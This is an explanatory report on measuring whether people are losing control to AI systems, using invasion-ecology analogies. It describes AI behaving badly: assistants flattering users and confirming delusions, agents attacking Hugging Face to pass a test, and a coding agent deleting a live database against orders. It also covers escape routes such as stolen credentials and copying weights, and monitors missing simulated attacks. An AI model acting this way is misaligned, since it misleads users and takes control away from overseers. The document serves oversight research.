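People can also lose influence without any agent breaking a rule, if they let AI systems form their opinions or make their choices. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone who values a forest might ask an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, and submit a text that does not express that value.

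The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as an assistant confirming a delusion, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe cases of handing over moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

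The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 daily cases. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice do not always return to say so.

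Risk varied widely with the subject of the conversation. It was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those on health and of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A study of office work alone could therefore miss most of the risk.

The assistants in these conversations most often distorted beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with them, which required no coordination. If millions of copies of a model share that habit, they can affect a whole population. Users may also encourage it. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. A company that trained its models to please users, or that lost customers to a more flattering rival, could strengthen the habit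 without intending to.

Such conversations appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. They measured the increase in conversations that users had rated, so a change in who left ratings could explain some or all of it. Their main results also come from one company's product in a single week, and an AI model classified the conversations. Its classifications were usually within one level of human judges' on a four-level scale, so it could still confuse moderate cases with mild ones.

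The study measures something narrower than a loss of human control. A person who regrets sending an AI-written love letter can write the next one without help. Sharma and colleagues also count losing a skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their figures therefore might not show whether a country still had enough people able to do the work of judges and tax officials.

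### Telling use of AI from loss of control

ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to an estimate cited by Sharma and colleagues. METR found that agents in AI companies were doing a significant amount of engineering work, including projects that would take human experts days or weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, most people who use AI agents at technology companies let them act with the employee's own permissions, without asking for approval at each step.

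These observations show that people delegate a great deal to AI systems, but delegation alone is not a loss of control. Suppose two cities each let an AI system decide 90% of applications for building permits. In the first, residents can appeal to an official whose ruling takes effect, and the staff could run the office themselves within a week. In the second, the same AI system hears the appeals, and everyone who knew the rules has left. Both cities would report the same level of AI use, but only the second has lost much of its control over permits.

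To tell the cities apart, one would have to measure what happens when people try to take a decision back:

| Area | Figure that shows use | Figure that would show loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Share that AI systems make | Share of people's attempts to reverse them that fail |
| Work | Share that AI systems do | Share that people could not resume within a set time |
| Agents | Number running | Share still running after an order to stop |
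| Rules | Number of organisations that rely on AI | Share of new limits on AI that organisations cannot carry out |

A rising share of failures across many institutions, including those that people would use to repair the others, would be evidence of a lasting loss of human control. A single failure would not be enough, since one office might recover with help from another. A low number of reversals would not be enough either. Officials might overturn few decisions because the decisions are good, because nobody checks them, or because officials can no longer overturn them. Testing a random sample of decisions would help separate these explanations.

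By these measures, people still had control at the end of the July incident. Once people knew what to stop, Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model that had led the attack.

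## What carries over from species to AI systems, and how to monitor them

People stopped the July attack once they knew about it, but pest-control records suggest that such successes become rare after a population has spread. It is uncertain how far those records apply to AI systems, because AI systems differ from rats and weeds in ways that make some ecological lessons too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

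### Faster growth and designed change

A weed has to grow and set seed before it can spread, whereas an AI agent could start a copy on another continent within minutes. Lag phases of several decades are therefore far too optimistic as an estimate of how long people would have to respond. Control methods that depend on distance may not apply at all. Crews can slow the spongy moth because it mostly advances through neighbouring forests, so they know where to set traps. AI agents move between accounts and data centres, so their spread has no geographic front to guard.

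Copying also makes AI systems harder to count than animals, because a system and its copies could be counted as one or as many. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult agents from other companies, and the household's network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can say which system was responsible.

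The ecological record is too pessimistic a guide to AI systems in one respect. Exact copies of a model share most of their weaknesses, whereas a wild population usually includes a few individuals that resist a poison.

AI systems could also adapt faster than species do. A weed that survives a herbicide can pass its resistance only to its descendants. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired, and could improve by design instead of depending on useful mutations. An agent that found a way past a security scan might send the method to every other agent the same night. Records of how quickly pests develop resistance would therefore underestimate how quickly AI systems could adapt.

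However, selection requires differences, and a million identical copies have few until they gain different memories, tools or instructions. Their goals may also have nothing to do with reproduction because, as *Instrumental succession* stresses, people engineered them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to pass a test. Assuming that every AI population will try to grow is therefore too pessimistic.

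Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to developers' existing checks. It would examine the whole system around a model instead of the model alone. This seems sensible, because a model that cannot reproduce by itself might do so once someone gives it a lasting memory, a payment account and a tool for starting copies.

### Dependence on hardware and customers

Lessons from ecology are too pessimistic for as long as people control the data centres and power stations that AI systems need to run, because people have no such control over the sunlight that weeds need. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems and out of their own test environments. Full escape, and infiltration of a company from inside, remain hypothetical.

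AI agents may be able to run on hardware without its owners' consent. Crawley and Tanaka write that agents could add to their numbers without permission by using stolen credentials, running a freely available model on hacked computers, copying their own weights to an outside server, or recruiting AI systems that are already running. Criminals already hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that no single switch could turn off a powerful AI system, because it runs on many machines. Cutting the power to a whole data centre would also stop everyone else's work there.

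People deploy most AI systems because they expect to profit from them, and some introduced species are valued for similar reasons. Foresters value the Douglas fir for its timber and beekeepers value the black locust for its nectar, although both trees became important invaders around Berlin. The Californian weeds that crews sprayed and dug up had few such defenders. Eradication records therefore make removing profitable AI systems look easier than it would be. Owners and customers would resist, and another company might deploy a similar system soon after.

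A compromise is also possible for species that are both useful and harmful. A forester can keep the trees in a plantation and pay to remove the seedlings that appear beyond it. Similarly, an AI company could be allowed to sell a system on condition that the company pays to find and stop copies running outside approved accounts. The people who profit would then bear more of the cost, but only if investigators could trace each stray copy to its source.

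People can also intervene through the companies that supply AI systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Rules for the three companies that make these models would reach most of the products, much as rules on ballast water reached many species at once. This concentration also means that one flaw could affect most of the products.

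### Systems that anticipate removal and people who change the rules

The rule for deciding when to stop looking for survivors is too optimistic for AI because a misaligned system, unlike a seed in the soil, might hide from a search or behave well until it ends. Repeated searches with the same tool may also add little. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. An eleventh run would probably miss most of the same 20, so the company would need a different kind of monitor to find them.

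Anticipation could also help people, because a system that expects a penalty may avoid the behavior that would trigger it. Weeds can't respond to penalties this way, so the comparison with ecology is too pessimistic here. Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an A-corp, which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, which a court could take away if the A-corp caused harm. AI systems that wanted to keep those resources would have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. But the proposal cannot deter an unauthorized agent that owns nothing a court can find, or one that expects to escape detection.

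Unlike resident species, people can also change the rules under which newcomers compete with them. For example, they can require a human judge to hear every appeal, or limit how many AI systems a bank may use to approve loans. Ecological measurements of how well residents resist invasion therefore don't apply to people. People might resist much better than native plants do, or they might lose this advantage by failing to agree on the rules.

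*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. Over four runs, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Many thought that current capabilities were insufficient, and that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible once they had spread as widely as in the scenario. These are opinions about an invented crisis, but they show that the power to change the rules is less useful when nobody knows what caused the problem.

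### Objections to the word "invasion"

Some critics object to invasion language even for plants and animals. The Undark opinion article *Invasion Metaphors in Conservation Biology Pose Real-World Risk* cites a 2018 paper in which Cynthia Taylor and Bryan Dewsbury warned that invasion metaphors blur facts with values and promote militaristic responses. Much of the dispute concerns comparisons between introduced species and human migrants. One group of scientists considers the parallels worth exploring, while another answered that they are scientifically flawed and open to political misuse. Laura Meyerson, an editor of the journal *Biological Invasions*, points out that the field studies people as the ones who introduce organisms, not as introduced organisms themselves.

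Applying invasion ecology to AI avoids the worst of these problems because it does not liken any group of people to pests. The word "invader" can still mislead, though, by drawing attention to the newcomer and away from whoever brought it. For example, OpenAI launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The word "rogue" has a similar fault, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues.

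The words people use for AI systems affect what they measure. People who count only rogue agents will overlook obedient ones that take over human roles. Treating every new AI system as an enemy will also lead people to condemn useful systems before measuring any harm. A better record would list who deployed a system and what it does, and leave the judgement about harm until later.

### What to count

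Many of the quantities that ecologists measure also apply to AI, because a population of any kind grows when additions exceed losses, but ecological values for them, such as an average lag of 40 years, do not carry over. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from theoretical models of populations and ecosystems.

Other warning systems track behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Something Mysterious Is Happening* describes seven patterns of behaviour that could signal a progression towards loss of control. Researchers have already seen some of these patterns in experiments or in deployed systems. An agent that evades its monitors is a reason to investigate, but people also need to know how many such agents there are and whether their number is growing, which one agent's behaviour does not reveal.

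*AgentPulse* (2026) is one of three sources that contain some of the data needed for monitoring. It scans a public catalogue of AI models and popular software projects every six hours for new agents that outside developers can use. It misses agents that companies build for their own staff, and it doesn't show how many people use each new product.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. In 92 of them, the system failed without an attacker provoking it, and 87 of those failures did real harm. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. Because the registry includes only disclosed events and does not record how many agents were in use, it cannot show whether failures per agent are becoming more common.

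Staufer and colleagues' index covers what agents are for and how people can stop them, but it ends in December 2025 and leaves out specialized systems and those that companies use only internally. Of its 240 entries on safety, 135 were blank because developers had published no information for them.

| What to count | What it would show | Existing data |
|---|---|---|
| New deployments | How many systems people are introducing | *AgentPulse*, for public agents only |
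| Unauthorized agents | Whether a population exists outside people's control | Kumar and colleagues, for disclosed incidents only |
| Growth rate | Whether additions exceed losses | No public source |
| Kinds of system | How many different problems defenders face | Staufer and colleagues, for 30 products |
| Overlap with human decisions | Which roles people could lose | Advertised uses only; no source covers final decisions |
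| Rivalry or cooperation | Whether the systems' separate effects would add up | Experiments and single incidents only |
| Ability to reverse a delegation | Whether people could take a role back | No direct measure; the index lists stop controls |

Registers of agents may not fill the gaps, because they can include invalid entries and omit agents that are running. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a voluntary scheme that records AI agents on public blockchains. By 13 May 2026, people had registered about 173,000 agents on three blockchains, but only about 57% of those agents had a valid registration file. The share ranged from 27% on one blockchain to 83% on another. A voluntary register would also likely miss unauthorized agents, which have no reason to register.

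Websites cannot reliably recognize agents either. Only seven of the 30 products in the index publish stable details that websites can use to verify them, and six imitate the traffic of a person using an ordinary browser. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that technical standards for digital identity are mature, but that no widely trusted organisation issues identities to AI agents.

Companies that rent out computing power may be better placed to count agents, because every agent needs computing power. They already meter their customers' use and could report how many agents run on their machines each week. This count would miss agents on private computers, and the companies would have to agree on what counts as one agent. A reasonable start is Crawley and Tanaka's rule that a controller and its helpers are one unit when they act as one.

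A useful count would also record who started each agent. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. Suppose the number of unauthorized agents rises from 1,000 to 1,200 in a week, including 300 released that week through accidents at AI companies. Without those releases, the population would have shrunk to 900, so preventing accidents would be enough to make it decline. If other agents had instead started all the new ones, the population would be sustaining itself.

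### Measuring roles, rivalry and reversal

The figures most relevant to human control are also the hardest to collect. To measure overlap, a court, bank or tax office could record who made the final decision in each case and who filled each vacancy. The index shows only that companies advertise 11 of the 30 agents for business functions such as hiring, sales and customer support. It could list an agent that sorts job applications for a manager under the same heading as one that rejects applicants itself.

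Ecologists test for competition by removing one competitor and watching the others. A company that uses several AI systems could test for rivalry in the same way, by switching one off for a day. If another system took over its work, the two were probably rivals for that work. If the others began to fail, they depended on it. The test would not show whether the systems had an agreement. Investigators would have to look for evidence of one in the systems' messages and in how they respond when they cannot predict one another.

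A documented stop control is weak evidence that people can take back work they have delegated to AI. Of the 30 products, 20 have one, while four that can act autonomously do not. Some business platforms may only let users stop every agent or none. Even if a tax office could stop its agents reliably, it could not take the work back if none of its staff could still assess a tax return.

Unannounced drills would show whether people can still take decisions back. Staff would work without an AI system for a day and try to overturn a random sample of its decisions.

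These measurements are most informative together, because an AI population's growth and its displacement of people can each happen without the other. The competition models suggest that monitoring matters most when many kinds of AI system enter different human roles and rarely compete with one another.

### Earlier detection or faster removal

Suppose ten unauthorized agents double in number every week. A security team that discovers them after four weeks will find 160 agents (10 × 2⁴), while one that takes eight weeks will find 2,560 (10 × 2⁸).

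The next table supposes that the team can shut down 1,000 agents at the end of each week, while the rest keep doubling.

| Change | Agents when discovered | Agents shut down per week | Agents three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 1,000 | 13,480 |
| Removal capacity doubled | 2,560 | 2,000 | 6,480 |
| Detection delay halved | 160 | Up to 1,000 | 0 |

Halving the delay achieves as much as increasing the team's capacity 16-fold. With the shorter delay, the team would have to remove more than 160 agents a week to make the population shrink. With the longer delay, the population is larger and the team would have to remove more than 2,560 a week, so doubling its capacity is not enough.

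Earlier detection is less valuable when a population grows slowly. In this example, halving the delay helps more than doubling capacity only if the original delay is longer than two doubling times. Agents that increase by 10% a week need about seven weeks to double, so an eight-week delay lets them grow only 2.1-fold. Halving that delay cuts the number discovered by about a third, so doubling the team's capacity would help more.

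The comparison also changes if the team can remove a fixed share of the agents, for example by cancelling credentials that many of them use. If it removes 40% after each weekly doubling, the population still grows by 20% a week. Detecting the population at 160 agents instead of 2,560 would then gain the team about 15 weeks but would not stop the growth. Removing 80% would make the population shrink by 60% a week. A team that cannot stop even small populations from growing should improve its removal methods before it spends more on detection.

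An eight-week delay is realistic. OpenAI began its full investigation nearly ten weeks after the first known note between its agents, though those agents were not multiplying. Axios reports that the company has since told staff to pause a suspicious activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule shortens the response to an alert but not the weeks before one. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

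The time people spend deciding what to do also adds to the delay. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) recommends early and scalable intervention, with risk thresholds that trigger a timely response. For example, a company might agree in advance to suspend new launches of a model if the number of unauthorized copies doubles two weeks in a row. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and responding to incidents with rogue agents. Because the practices are voluntary, a company can still choose to wait.

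### When to eradicate and when to contain

Eradication is a sensible aim when there are few copies and people know every machine that holds one. The owner can stop the agents, cancel their credentials and delete the weights and backups. If each copy independently has a 99% chance of being removed, the chance of removing all of them is about 82% for 20 copies, but less than one in 20,000 for 1,000 copies.

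Removing every copy matters more with AI than with many species. A few surviving moths may die out for lack of mates, but one stored set of weights is enough to restart the population. People who aren't sure they have found every host should keep monitoring after the last known agent stops.

Once a company has published a model's weights, eradicating the model is no longer realistic, because anyone may have downloaded them and no search can rule that out. Containment then means limiting where the model can run and what it can access. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly concludes that once dangerous systems exist, governance has to focus on their use, because rules about training come too late.

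Axios describes a 2024 proposal to build AI chips that work only with a valid licence. People could then restrict AI systems without having to find every copy. But the chips would have to withstand skilled attempts to bypass the licence, and the countries with access to them would have to coordinate. Older chips and others built without the licence requirement would keep working, so the restriction would become effective only as people replaced them.

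Systems that people rely on should also be contained at first, even when their owners know every host they run on. If a hospital switched off the software that schedules its operations, patients could suffer before the staff had relearned the work. The hospital could instead stop expanding the software's duties, train people to do the scheduling and then withdraw the software in stages. Removing AI from one role may be feasible even when removing it everywhere is not. A country could take AI systems out of its courts and still use them in its factories, if it had enough judges.

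Keeping the ability to eradicate a population is easier than regaining it. *Robot Evolution* (2021), on robots that can evolve, recommends allowing them to reproduce only in one or a few central facilities, where people could count them, limit the number made each day and halt production. An AI company has a similar advantage while its model runs only on servers it controls, but loses it when it publishes the weights. Outside researchers and small companies benefit from published weights, so this is a reason to be cautious about publishing the most dangerous models rather than to oppose all publication.

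### False alarms, privacy and cost

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when unauthorized agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a million running agents are unauthorized, and the monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It correctly flags 90 agents and wrongly flags 9,999, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is genuine. If staff spent 30 minutes on each alert, they would need about 5,000 hours. If they paused every flagged agent instead, they would interrupt about 110 authorized agents for each unauthorized one.

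A second check with the same accuracy would leave 81 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, which staff could manage, but it would also raise the number of missed agents from 10 to 19. The second check removes false alerts only if its errors differ from those of the first. If both monitors flag an ordinary software update as an attack, the false alert remains. Staff could reserve automatic shutdown for the most dangerous actions and use slower checks elsewhere, because wrongly pausing a shopping agent is much less serious than wrongly pausing a hospital system.

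Monitoring an AI agent can also mean monitoring its user. An agent that answers someone's email and books their medical appointments handles information that the person may not want an AI company or a government to read. Arbel and colleagues compare the rules that require banks to know their customers with rules linking each agent's actions to a person. The registry proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* would trace an agent's ownership to a national or accredited digital identity. Either arrangement could help investigators find the person responsible for an agent, but it could also expose a journalist's research or a dissident's plans.

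Much of the monitoring can be done without access to private data. Cloud companies can report how many agents they run without handing over messages, and an office can publish how many AI decisions its staff reversed without naming the people affected. An independent registry could record who owns each agent and disclose it only after an incident and with a court's permission. Small totals can still identify people, however, and searching for explicit coordination does require access to some messages. Limiting that search to agents already under suspicion would protect more users, but investigators would miss agreements among agents that nobody suspects.

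The greatest expense may be keeping people ready for work they rarely do. A tax office that keeps enough trained assessors to replace its AI system pays for both the assessors and the system. Managers will be tempted to save the money, as governments were with spare screwworm factories, especially after several years without a failure. If a high count of unauthorized agents brings penalties, companies also have a reason to underreport them, so outside inspectors would need to check some of the figures.

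Another objection is that the danger is too remote to justify these measures. In their dispute with Boudry over how close uncontrolled evolution is, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That principle supports cost-effective measures such as counting agents from records that cloud companies already keep, and holding drills in a few important offices. A rule that tied every agent to its user's national identity would reduce privacy far more, and would need much better evidence that an uncontrolled population was likely.
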